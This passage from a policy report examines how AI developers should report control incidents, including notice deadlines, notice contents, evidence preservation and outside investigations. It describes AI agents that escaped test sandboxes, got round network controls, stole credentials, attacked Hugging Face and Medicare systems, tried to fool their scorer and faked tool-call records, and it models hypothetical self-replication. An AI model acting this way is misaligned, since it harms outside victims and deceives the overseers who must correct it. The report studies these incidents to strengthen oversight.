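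A second method is to search old records again with better tools. Anthropic's first search found three of its four known incidents, and the company discovered the fourth only while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. An authority could require a repeat search of a sample of records each year and compare the results with the reports filed. The search tools need checking too. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

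A developer that files no reports deserves particular attention. It may have excellent controls, run few agents or not be looking for incidents, and an authority can tell which is true only if it knows how much the developer tests and monitors. Missing reports are much harder to notice than unnecessary ones, so a new rule should start with a fairly low threshold and a date for reviewing it. After a year, officials would have data they could use to narrow the rule.

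## How soon the first notice should come

According to AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, a post on a commentary blog, Anthropic discovered on 28 September that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and it told the police on 7 October. That was nine days after Anthropic discovered the tip, but more than two months after the model sent it in July. Hoefer points out that this episode has at least three possible starting points for a reporting deadline. If a law requires notice within 72 hours but doesn't say when that period begins, the company can choose the starting point that suits it.

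### When the clock starts

A legislature can count from the event, from its detection, from the moment the developer reasonably believes it happened, or from confirmation.

Counting the deadline from the event gives developers a reason to monitor their agents, because the time they spend not noticing also counts. But the deadline can pass before the developer discovers the incident. A 72-hour deadline counted from the Medicare break-in would have expired on 22 June, weeks before OpenAI began the review that found it. A developer that discovers an incident after the deadline is already in breach, and may decide that silence is safer than a late report. This starting point works best for events a company cannot fail to notice, such as its own payment of a ransom. CIRCIA, the US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, requires a company to report a ransom payment within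 24 hours of making it, according to the text in the U.S. Code.

If the reporting period starts at detection, a developer can delay it by not looking for incidents, or dispute what counts as detection. On 27 June, one of OpenAI's tools flagged suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to the hacking tests but saw no need to stop them. OpenAI could argue that it had detected only the activity it expected from those tests. Developers have a reason to make automated alarms less sensitive if an alarm starts the reporting period, and to leave alarms unread if the period starts only when a person understands the alarm. A statute could reduce both problems by treating what any employee or contractor knows as the developer's knowledge, and by treating an unread alarm as read after a day.

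The reasonable-belief standard allows some time to rule out a fault in the monitoring tool. A company could prolong this stage, for example by sending the question to executives who are slow to answer. CISA anticipated this in the commentary on its proposed CIRCIA rule, quoted in Mondaq's *Proposed Rule Issued To Implement Cyber Incident Reporting For Critical Infrastructure Act*. The agency expects the preliminary analysis to take "hours, not days" and to happen among technical experts rather than executives. The US Defense Department sets a lower standard for its contractors, who must report activities that "may have" occurred, according to JD Supra. The difference could have mattered in July. Hugging Face announced on the 16th that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, while OpenAI was testing autonomous agents' ability to hack. Under a "may have" standard, a regulator could argue that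 the reporting period began that day. Under reasonable belief, it more likely began on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found the stolen credentials.

A reporting deadline that starts at confirmation is the easiest to exploit, because the company decides when it is sure. Under the US disclosure rule for public companies, for example, the four-business-day deadline starts only when the company decides that an incident is material to investors. The securities regulator requires companies to decide without unreasonable delay, which leads to arguments about what is unreasonable. An AI developer would have even more to investigate before it felt sure, including whether the agent knew that its target was real. In August 2026, technology companies proposed removing that question in draft guidelines for SAFE, a body that would collect incident reports. As Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue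 AI agents* (2026) quotes them, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable."

Reasonable belief is the best general rule, as long as it is judged by what a competent engineer would have concluded from the developer's records. A lower "may have" standard makes sense if an agent might still be active outside the developer's control.

### Why monitoring may matter more than the deadline

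A deadline that starts at detection or later has no effect if nobody detects the event. Ortega proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, but doesn't specify how actively they should look for incidents. In the Medicare case, that omission would have mattered more than the deadline. The table shows how long the warning to Services Australia would have taken if OpenAI had been faster at one stage or both.

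| Change | Detection | Reporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 days | 29 days | 83 days |
| Notice within 24 hours of detection | 54 days | 1 day | 55 days |
| Detection within three days | 3 days | 29 days | 32 days |
| Both | 3 days | 1 day | 4 days |

A monitoring duty needs its own time limit. For example, a law could require developers to check each day's network records within three days for any test that might have internet access. The notice period could then start on the day the developer found the incident or the day a proper check would have found it, whichever came first, so that skipping the check would not delay the deadline.

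The main difficulty is judging what a proper check would have found, especially when the agent used an ordinary website, as in the false police tip case. A regulator could measure detection directly by staging harmless escapes. An outside tester would have an agent contact a server set up for the purpose, then time how long the developer takes to notice. Monitoring is also expensive when a company has billions of runs to check, though a company that can afford that many runs can probably afford an automated reviewer for them.

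### Deadlines in other industries

In other industries, deadlines for a company's first notice range from immediate to 15 days. These industries differ mainly in how quickly the danger can spread and what officials can do about it.

| Field | First notice due | Clock starts when |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation accidents | Immediately | The accident happens |
| US nuclear power plants | 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity | The plant discovers the event |
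| US research on engineered organisms | 24 hours | An organism escapes containment |
| EU financial companies (DORA) | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | The company classifies the incident as major |
| EU essential and important services (NIS2) | 24 hours | The company becomes aware of a significant incident |
| US critical infrastructure (CIRCIA, not yet in force) | 72 hours | The company reasonably believes an incident occurred |
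| EU medical devices | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on severity | The manufacturer becomes aware |

Nuclear plants must report within hours because officials may have to evacuate people. Ortega reports that the governor of Pennsylvania announced a partial evacuation about 56 hours after the Three Mile Island accident, and that Soviet authorities evacuated the town nearest Chernobyl after 36 hours. A notice that arrived after 72 hours would have been too late for either decision. After the first call, a US plant must keep reporting whether its protective measures are working.

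Airlines must notify accident investigators by the fastest means available, because investigators need to reach the wreckage before anyone disturbs it. A laboratory must report the escape of an engineered organism even if nobody has fallen ill, which makes this rule the closest parallel to an AI agent leaving its sandbox.

NIS2, the EU's directive on network security, requires companies to report an incident in stages. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, summarises these as an early warning within 24 hours, an incident notification within 72 hours and a report after one month. Under Article 23, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, the early warning must indicate, where applicable, whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The recitals in *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110* explain that this warning should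 contain only what the authority needs to know about the incident and what the company needs to seek help. According to the text on Springlex (2022), the authority must reply within 24 hours where possible, and give advice on containing the damage if the company asks.

DORA gives a financial company only four hours to send the first notice once it has classified an incident as major. One bank's failure can quickly affect others that share its payment systems or suppliers. The 24-hour limit discourages banks from delaying the classification, but a bank that recognises a major incident after the limit has passed still gets four hours from that point.

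CIRCIA is meant to help victims under attack and warn other potential targets, CISA explains in Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026). The statute forbids CISA to require a report sooner than 72 hours after an organization reasonably believes an incident has occurred, even if the attack is spreading. CISA then has 24 hours to make the reported information available to other federal agencies. None of these duties applies yet. CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). A law firm writing in the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

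Medical-device manufacturers get more time because they often learn of an injury from a hospital and have to find out whether the device caused it. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 allows 2 days for a serious public health threat, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health, and 15 for other serious incidents. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it within the same period. AI legislation should copy this rule because it stops companies from using uncertainty as an excuse to delay.

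### Where the comparison with AI fails

In most of these fields, the company that reports is the one that had the accident or suffered the attack. Under NIS2, for example, a company can use its early warning to ask for help with its own systems. An AI developer may be reporting damage to somebody else, who needs the warning more urgently than any regulator does. The SAFE draft would have members notify affected organisations "as soon as possible" and would give members four business days to report to SAFE itself. An AI law needs both duties, and it should let the developer warn the victim without waiting for the authority.

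Some incidents with agents also have no obvious start time, unlike a plane crash. According to AI Central, Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, disclosed that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised edits and sent millions of automated requests to its services. Wikimedia believes the requests may have contributed to a partial outage in May. No single request was an incident, so a reporting deadline needs a rule for when a series of events becomes one. The deadline could run from when the developer first has reason to connect them.

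Some failures happen too fast for any notice to stop them. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading systems reacted to each other and the market lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. A one-hour reporting deadline would not have helped. When events move that fast, developers need controls that stop agents automatically, and a report can only help with what remains to be done afterwards.

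Finally, aviation and nuclear regulators can act on what they learn. Ortega notes that the US aviation regulator closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. It could do this because it controlled the airspace and could track the traffic itself. An AI authority might only be able to phone the developer and the victim. A very short deadline is less valuable if the authority can do nothing else overnight, though the calls may still be worth making.

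### A calendar for Hugging Face

On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The usual deadlines in the table run from that day. The table assumes an authority that has staff ready to respond and the power to question the developer.

| Deadline | Date | Situation | What an authority could still have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 21 July | OpenAI announced its finding before it had contained the models | Ask the outside storage service to preserve the agents' account; press OpenAI to stop related models |
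| 72 hours | 23 July | Containment was incomplete | Check whose credentials the agents had taken; ask other developers to search their own tests |
| 5 days | 25 July | Containment was incomplete | Ask for a list of related models and evidence that each had stopped |
| 7 days | 27 July | OpenAI would still be shutting down another version two days later | Make the same check, with less time to act on the answer |
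| 15 days | 4 August | Anthropic had disclosed three intrusions of its own | Mainly investigate and compare the cases |

No reporting deadline counted from 20 July could have protected Hugging Face from the attack, because Hugging Face had cut off the intruders a week earlier. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July, so a notice within 24 hours would have given officials little that they could not soon read in the news. It would have helped by letting them ask questions while the models were still running.

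It is unclear how much a quick warning to other testers would have helped. UK AISI caught its own agents acting against outsiders a week after OpenAI's announcement. A private notice might have contained more useful detail, but the public announcement did not prevent this second incident.

When the clock starts matters much more than how many days it runs. If it had started with the discovery of the server seizure on 5 July, a 24-hour notice would have been due on 6 July, the day before OpenAI resumed the tests. A five-day notice would have been due on 10 July, one day before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Of the five deadlines, only the 24-hour one would have given an outside authority a chance to question the restart before it happened.

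The attack lasted only three days. If OpenAI had recognised the break-in as soon as it began on 11 July, a 24-hour deadline would have expired on 12 July, while the agents were still inside, and a 72-hour deadline on 14 July, after Hugging Face had removed them.

### A calendar for Medicare

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August at the latest. Counting from that date gives the following deadlines:

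| Deadline | Date | Days before OpenAI's actual email |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 13 August | 28 |
| 72 hours | 15 August | 26 |
| 5 days | 17 August | 24 |
| 7 days | 19 August | 22 |
| 15 days | 27 August | 14 |

On any of these dates, an authority could have told Services Australia to close the way in, replace any exposed credentials and search its records for other intruders. The value of a notice fell gradually in this case, because each day gave strangers another chance to find the same weakness. The slowest deadline would have brought the warning forward by 14 days, and a 24-hour deadline would have brought it forward by 28.

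These gains depend on somebody reading the notice promptly and passing it on, which did not happen with OpenAI's email. Ortega proposes designated contacts at both the developer and the agency, with a telephone line or email address that staff monitor around the clock. Without this, a notice could sit unread at the agency for a day, which would cancel the advantage of a 24-hour deadline over a 48-hour one.

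In the case of the false police tip, by contrast, the delay probably changed nothing. A 72-hour deadline from detection would have fallen on 1 October, six days before Anthropic told the police. But according to AI Central, the tip had landed in the website's spam filter, and the police confirmed that a person has to review any tip before it reaches an investigator. The delay was still discourteous, and a different tip might have led to an innocent person's arrest.

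### A hypothetical calculation for self-replication

Self-replication is the clearest reason for a very short deadline, because the AI system could keep copying itself while the developer prepares its notice. Suppose one unauthorised copy is running on an outside machine and the number of copies doubles every 12 hours. After *t* hours there would be 2^(*t*/12) copies.

| Time | Doublings | Copies |
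|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2 | 4 |
| 72 hours | 6 | 64 |
| 5 days | 10 | 1,024 |
| 7 days | 14 | 16,384 |
| 15 days | 30 | About 1.07 billion |

The copies would run out of computing power long before reaching the last figure. Each copy needs a machine that has suitable processors and that the system can reach and take over. If there were 1,000 such machines, the copies would fill them in just under five days, so there would be no more copies after 15 days than after seven. A shortage of machines therefore weakens the case for requiring notice within seven days rather than 15, but not the case for requiring it within 24 hours rather than seven days.

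Containment work grows at the same rate. To keep the number of copies from rising, responders would have to shut down as many in each 12-hour period as existed at its start. After a day that would be four machines, which a few people could handle by telephone. After three days it would be 64, possibly in many countries, and after a week 16,384.

The times in the table start from the first copy, but a legal deadline would usually start later. If the developer took one day to notice the copy and another 72 hours to report it, there would be 256 copies by then. Under these assumptions, the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for self-exfiltration looks too long, even if the developer detects the first copy immediately.

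The result depends heavily on the doubling time, and nobody has measured one outside a laboratory. The times from Palisade Research's experiments are a poor guide, because the researchers supplied the targets. If copies doubled every two days instead, there would be only about three after 72 hours and 11 after a week. Defenders might also find some copies on their own. Although the calculation is not a forecast, a legislature can't know the doubling time in advance, and an unnecessary 24-hour notice would do much less harm than a week's delay during fast growth.

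### False alarms, distraction and bad information

The experience with CIRCIA shows why companies object to broad reporting duties. Commenters feared that its definition of an incident would flood CISA with reports of minor events, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA expected more than 200,000 reports and costs of over $2.6 billion by 2033, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024). But the draft rule covered an estimated 300,000 organisations, while only a few companies train frontier models. The disclosures of July to October 2026 suggest that four of these companies would file about 90 reports a year. Even if nine out of ten early notices were false alarms, an authority would receive about 900 a year from those four, or two to three a day.

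The harm from a false alarm depends on how people respond. If a developer wrongly warns a company that an agent has its password, the company changes the password unnecessarily. If an authority wrongly tells cloud providers that an AI system is spreading, they might shut down machines that legitimate customers depend on. A developer can still report suspected spreading to the authority early, but the authority should ask for evidence, such as a server address or a log entry, before it asks anybody to disconnect customers.

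Distraction is a more serious concern in the first hours, when the same few engineers may have to both stop the agents and explain what happened. Under NIS2's recitals, governments should ensure that reporting does not divert a company's resources from handling the incident. If DORA's four-hour deadline had run from the July alarm about an attack on OpenAI's own systems, it would have expired 90 minutes before staff began stopping the tests. With 24 hours, the engineers could have stopped the agents first and left the notice to a colleague. CIRCIA also lets a third party, such as a law firm or an incident-response company, file the report for a company, though the company keeps the legal duty to report.

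A company subject to several laws has a further distraction, since each law's deadline may run from a different point. Wiley's *Cyber Reporting Considerations*, a law firm's guide, describes conflicting deadlines as a challenge for companies whose incidents cross jurisdictions. It also warns that defence contractors who knowingly miss their 72-hour deadline may face claims of fraud against the government. AI developers have the same problem on a smaller scale, and the simplest solution is for authorities to accept a common first notice. Longer deadlines would not help much, because companies would still have to track all of them.

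Early information is often wrong, but some kinds are more reliable than others. After studying the incidents for longer, Anthropic changed its account of what its models had believed, but the intrusions were not in doubt. An engineer can usually establish within a day that an agent reached a certain server, even if the reason takes weeks to find. The first notice should therefore stick to observed facts and mark anything uncertain. CIRCIA similarly requires details only "to the extent applicable and available" and makes companies send an update when substantially new or different information emerges.

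In the Medicare case, a two-line warning on the first day, saying that credentials might be affected, would have been more useful to Services Australia than the apparently mistaken assurance it received a month later.

### Different deadlines for different events

The deadline for the first notice should depend mainly on whether the situation could get worse and whether anyone outside the company could prevent that. A single deadline would be easier to remember, but it would be either too slow for an escaped system or unnecessarily fast for a harmless message. Legislatures usually set the shortest deadlines for the gravest harms, but the severity of a harm is a poor guide to how urgently it needs reporting. Death is the worst outcome on most lists, yet an early report may do nothing for the person who has died, while an agent that has injured nobody may still be copying itself.

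| Event | First notice to the authority | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent, or a copy of its weights, may still be outside the developer's control | Immediately, and within 24 hours at most | Every hour may add copies or victims |
| An agent has defeated monitoring or a means of stopping it during a test | Within 72 hours, and always before the test resumes | A restart may repeat the failure |
| An agent entered an outside system or took credentials, but the developer has stopped it | Within 72 hours | The victim's systems may still be exposed |
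| An agent sent a false message or form that did no apparent damage | Within 7 days | Officials need to look for similar cases |
| A reportable near-miss that is over | Within 15 days | The main purpose is learning |

Whenever an incident affects an outsider, the developer should also warn that person or organisation as soon as it knows whom to contact, and within 24 hours. Under this rule, the developer would have warned the Philadelphia police by 29 September, even though its notice to the authority would not have been due for several more days.

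The condition about resuming a test matters most in the second row. A plain 72-hour deadline would have let OpenAI restart its tests in July before reporting the seized server. Requiring notice first would make the developer explain why the same thing would not happen again, without giving the authority a veto. A developer might try to avoid this by calling the next test a new one, but a statute could prevent that by covering any test that uses the same models or environment.

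The four-business-day deadline in the SAFE draft doesn't suit the urgent cases, because agents keep working at weekends. If an incident is found on a Friday, the deadline is the following Thursday, six days later. Under the hypothetical doubling rate, one copy would have become 4,096 by then.

The weakness of this scheme is that a developer must classify the event before it knows which deadline applies, and it has an interest in choosing the longest. So a developer that is unsure should have to meet the shortest deadline that could plausibly apply. For example, if it can't tell whether an agent is still running on somebody else's machine, it has not yet regained control, so it has 24 hours to give first notice.

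## The follow-up report and the root-cause analysis

An engineer can write a first notice from a few log entries, but investigators may need weeks, the agent's full records and a working copy of the model to explain the agent's behaviour.

### What belongs in the first notice

To decide whom to warn and whether anything still needs stopping, officials who receive a first notice need to know what the developer has observed, whether the activity has stopped, who may be affected and whom to call. The form should accept "unknown" as an answer to whether the activity has stopped. Otherwise a company may write that it has stopped once it has dealt with the agents it knows about. OpenAI staff reported the whole family of research models behind the Hugging Face attack shut down by 23 July, then found another version six days later.

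The notice should also include account names, server addresses and a way to recognise each stolen credential. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared such details and discovered that they were investigating the same attack. A notice can be useful even if its author does not know who is responsible. On 16 July, Hugging Face could not name the model that had attacked it. But it explained that the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing system, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Any company with a similar system could have checked it for the same weaknesses.

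The cause, the number of agents and the full damage can wait for the follow-up report. The motive should wait too, because early accounts of motive are unreliable. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the agents had been looking for answers to their test. A month later, investigators who had studied the agents' records concluded that the agents had spent most of their effort learning how the test's scoring program worked.

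The table below shows a hypothetical notice dated 20 July, the day OpenAI made the connection between its agents and the break-in. OpenAI did not file this notice, which uses only facts the company had by then.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What OpenAI has observed | Agents in an internal test of hacking ability kept Hugging Face credentials in an account at an outside storage service. Hugging Face's own investigation found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. |
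| What OpenAI suspects | Its agents carried out the intrusion that Hugging Face announced on 16 July. |
| Has the activity stopped? | Unknown. OpenAI has stopped the active runs of this test and is blocking new ones. It has not confirmed that every related model has stopped. |
| Who may be affected | Hugging Face, which has already replaced two of the credentials; the owner of the storage account; possibly others. |
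| Earlier events | On 5 July OpenAI found an unauthorised administrator on the server from which its agents fetch software. It does not know whether the events are connected. |
| Not yet known | When the intrusion began, how the agents got out, how many took part, what they took and why. |
| Identifiers | Account, server and credential details follow by a secure channel. |
| Contact | Name and telephone number of the incident lead, who answers day and night. |

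The entry on earlier events shows that OpenAI had a warning two weeks before, so a company would be most inclined to leave it out. It is also the entry most likely to prompt a useful question from officials.

### The fields in California and the EU

California's SB 53 requires four pieces of information in a report, and the EU's list is longer. The fields in the European Commission's reporting template follow the Code of Practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm act legal lists nine items, the first seven of which belong in the initial report.

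| Information | California SB 53 | EU Code and template |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Date of the incident | Start and end dates, or best approximations |
| Description | A short, plain statement | The chain of events that led to the incident |
| Why the event is reportable | Yes | Not a separate item |
| Model | Whether the incident involved internal use | Which model |
| Harm and victims | Not a separate item | Yes |
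| Evidence of the model's involvement | Not a separate item | A description of what is available |
| Response | Not a separate item | What the provider has done or plans to do, and what it recommends to the authorities |
| Root cause | No | In a later report |
| Related patterns, including near-misses | No | In a later report |

A developer could complete California's form in an hour, but an official who read it might not learn whom to warn or whether the agent was still running. The EU list covers the victims and the response. Its weakness as a first notice is that it also requires the chain of events, which OpenAI needed weeks to reconstruct. The Code sensibly lets a provider record that information is missing, and it matches the required detail to the severity of the incident. A legislature that wants notice within 24 hours could require something like the specimen first and the EU's seven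 items a few days later.

The ninth EU item could miss warnings of control incidents because it covers only patterns that a provider detects in "post-market monitoring", which means watching a model after its release. The alarm that OpenAI's staff dismissed on 27 June came from a test, so on a literal reading the company could leave it out. A statute should require the report to include any earlier alarm or near-miss that may be connected to the incident.

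### Interim updates and the final report

The Code requires a provider that has filed an initial report to send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident. The final report, which includes the root-cause analysis, is due within 60 days after resolution. If OpenAI had filed its initial report on 25 July, the last day allowed under the Code's five-day limit, the first update would have been due on 22 August. If the incident had been resolved on 29 July, when staff shut down the last known version of the research model, the final report would have been due on 27 September.

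The deadline for the root-cause analysis therefore depends on what counts as resolution. A developer could postpone the analysis by arguing that an incident stays open while it rebuilds its systems. The updates due every four weeks make such a delay tedious but don't prevent it. A statute could treat an incident as resolved once the agents have stopped and the developer has cut off their access. It could also set a final date, such as 120 days after the first notice, by which the developer must explain the cause as far as it can.

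An update should list what has changed since the previous one: newly found victims, systems that are now safe, and statements that turned out to be wrong. OpenAI revised its public account of the Hugging Face attack several times, for instance to mention limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such changes are not a failure as long as companies date them, because dated corrections preserve a record of what the company knew and when. Companies will hesitate less to report early if the form treats corrections as routine. The Commission's template could help with this, and Act legal says one would expect it to have a field marking a report as initial, intermediate or final.

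According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, providers that sign the Code must also monitor the press, research papers and incident databases, and let outsiders report incidents to them. Signatories must keep their documentation for at least five years.

### Preserving the evidence

An agent's transcript records its written reasoning, the commands it issued (known as tool calls) and the results it received. Investigators reconstruct an incident by matching transcripts with records from the network, the machines and the victim. The US agencies' October practices, as the National Law Review summarises them, ask developers to keep several kinds of evidence:

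- Model weights and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at stages of training. With these, investigators can run the same model again and look for the stage at which a behaviour first appeared.
- The test environment, since a model may act differently in other surroundings.
- Time-stamped logs that agents cannot alter, detailed enough to reconstruct their reasoning and tool calls.
- Rejected actions and tool calls. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that was trying to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way round them. A log of successful commands alone would not show that the agent had met a limit and kept going.

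CISA warns that logs can be useless if they arrive late, lack key details or carry unreliable timestamps, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. The Hugging Face investigators had trouble with timestamps because the transcripts OpenAI gave them had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. They had to estimate the missing times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

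The victim's logs are especially valuable because the agent usually did not write them. A Mitiga contributor to TechRadar advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim rather than evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 logged events from its side of the attack, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Commercial AI services had refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran a freely available Chinese model on its own machines. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside service.

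Containment can destroy evidence. Engineers wipe compromised machines to make them safe, and automatic resets had already erased parts of many OpenAI transcripts. Developers should copy the affected systems before cleaning them, unless the delay would let an agent continue. Containment can also preserve evidence but make it unusable. After the attack, OpenAI encrypted the research model, which had done most of the damage, and barred its own researchers from running it. This was a reasonable precaution, but it also prevented experiments with the model.

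Legal advice can also get in the way. The National Law Review's contributors suggest running investigations under a lawyer's direction to keep them confidential, and they warn that keeping reasoning records may conflict with privacy and deletion rules. A reporting law should settle both points. It could require developers to hand over the facts and logs while leaving their lawyers' advice confidential, and let them keep incident records they would otherwise have to delete.

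### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour while its own inquiry was still going on. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their methods and findings.

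They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board that the agents improvised on OpenAI's software server. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search the company's systems themselves. To check how complete their records were, they picked 100 messages at random and, for each one, looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that their records covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

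About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Each had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The agents that were given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

In a short summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents took four hours to find a method that produced the right flag for any task. But they believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They therefore tried to fool the scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for records that would show how it worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could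 apparently have cheated without attacking anyone.

The same belief gave agents a reason to falsify their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain tool calls that agents successfully faked. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". Every fake the investigators found was a small, obvious test, though they could not rule out more convincing ones. These fakes are the strongest practical reason for keeping logs where agents cannot access them.

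#### The limits of the investigation

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so no human could have read them in six days. The investigators had AI agents read them and checked what they could by hand. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 percent of the attackers. The October practices, written later, recommend having people verify key facts and cross-checking with models from a different family than the one under investigation.

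The investigators' own examples show the reason for that advice. One attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description. The investigators' agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Another of their agents missed a large amount of data for one of the charts. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that their AI agents had lied, but are not confident they would have noticed.

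OpenAI also chose the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the planned fixes would work. The company could remove any non-public information. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and cut some details of how the research model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They also admit they considered whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

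These terms are generous for a voluntary visit but poor for an accident inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR itself wants inquiries into the worst incidents to be led or reviewed by independent researchers who can run the models involved and study their training data. By that standard, the August investigation fell short on both kinds of access.

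### OpenAI's account and Redwood's

METR and Redwood produced a joint report, which Redwood published along with Greenblatt's summary. Redwood did no separate investigation, so the two organisations' agreement is not independent confirmation. OpenAI drew partly on the joint work for its own report, which Wijk and colleagues had not seen before publication. The joint report and OpenAI's report cover different material and conflict in two places.

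| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Main period | April to July | 7–13 July |
| Agents' aim at Hugging Face | Finding solutions to the test | Mainly learning how the scorer worked |
| Falsified records | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders and monitors see | Some results in the transcripts were fake |
| Origins in training | Examined | Outside the agreed questions |
| Failed safeguards and repairs | Examined | Outside the agreed questions |

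The joint report is more convincing about the agents' aim, because agents that could already produce a valid flag had little use for an answer key. The difference affects the remedy, since hiding the answers would not stop an agent that wants to study the scorer. The two statements about the falsified records may refer to different logs, but a regulator should ask OpenAI which logs its monitors read.

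OpenAI's report is stronger on causes. It attributes the attack to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents with more time to work were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI also found that models had earned rewards for cheating during training. One model that had to recreate a program it could not see exploited a weakness in the set-up to copy the original, and training reinforced the trick.

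CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI validate key findings, but the outside researchers who studied the agents' behaviour did not examine this account of training. The account is plausible and fits the evidence, but no independent party has publicly confirmed it.

### Why an agent's stated reasoning may not reveal the cause

The agents' written reasoning was unusually frank. They discussed how to deceive the scorer and seemed to assume that it would not read their reasoning, possibly because OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for what they write there. Investigators will not always have such frank reasoning to work from, as Anthropic's retracted claims about its models' beliefs show.

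An agent's reasoning, even when honest, can explain only part of an incident. Agents wrote that they joined the attack because the board's research would be useful and because they wanted to help their peers, though they recognised that joining was outside their tasks. That explains their decision but not why hundreds of them had the same inclination. OpenAI traces the inclination to training in which models were rewarded for working with other agents, and to rare cases in which they learned to improvise ways of doing so. The agents' transcripts from July would not contain that history.

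A better test of a suspected cause is to change one condition and run the model again. Investigators could give the agents solvable tasks, remove the message board or state the limits more clearly, then see whether the attacks stop. They would have to run each version many times, because one run without attacks would prove little. Participants in NIST's May workshop noted that AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

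OpenAI ran an experiment of this kind after the attack. Agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the hacking test when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. The result suggests that these are a useful safeguard, but it does not show what caused the behaviour. Investigators would need the original model, running in isolation, and its earlier checkpoints to determine the cause.

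### How long a sound analysis takes

Wijk and colleagues had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, which would have made their result much weaker. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They didn't get a set that covered most of the agents on the board until the third visit, when they also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that organised much of the work.

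OpenAI published its report 37 days after recognising that the agents at Hugging Face were its own, while it was still reviewing how it had handled the early warnings. If the largest known control incident took five or six weeks to reconstruct, the Code's limit of 60 days after resolution is fair, and an incident in which a single agent fills in the wrong form should take far less time. Explaining how training produced the behaviour may take longer than the limit allows. In that case, the developer should state in the final report which questions remain open and when it expects to answer them, rather than present a guess as a conclusion.

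### Recovery before restart

A developer should not have to finish the analysis before it resumes all work, but it needs to know enough to avoid a repeat. Under the October practices, it should rebuild from verified versions of the weights and software, and test its monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms. It should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. Leaders then record why they decided to restart and what risk they accepted.

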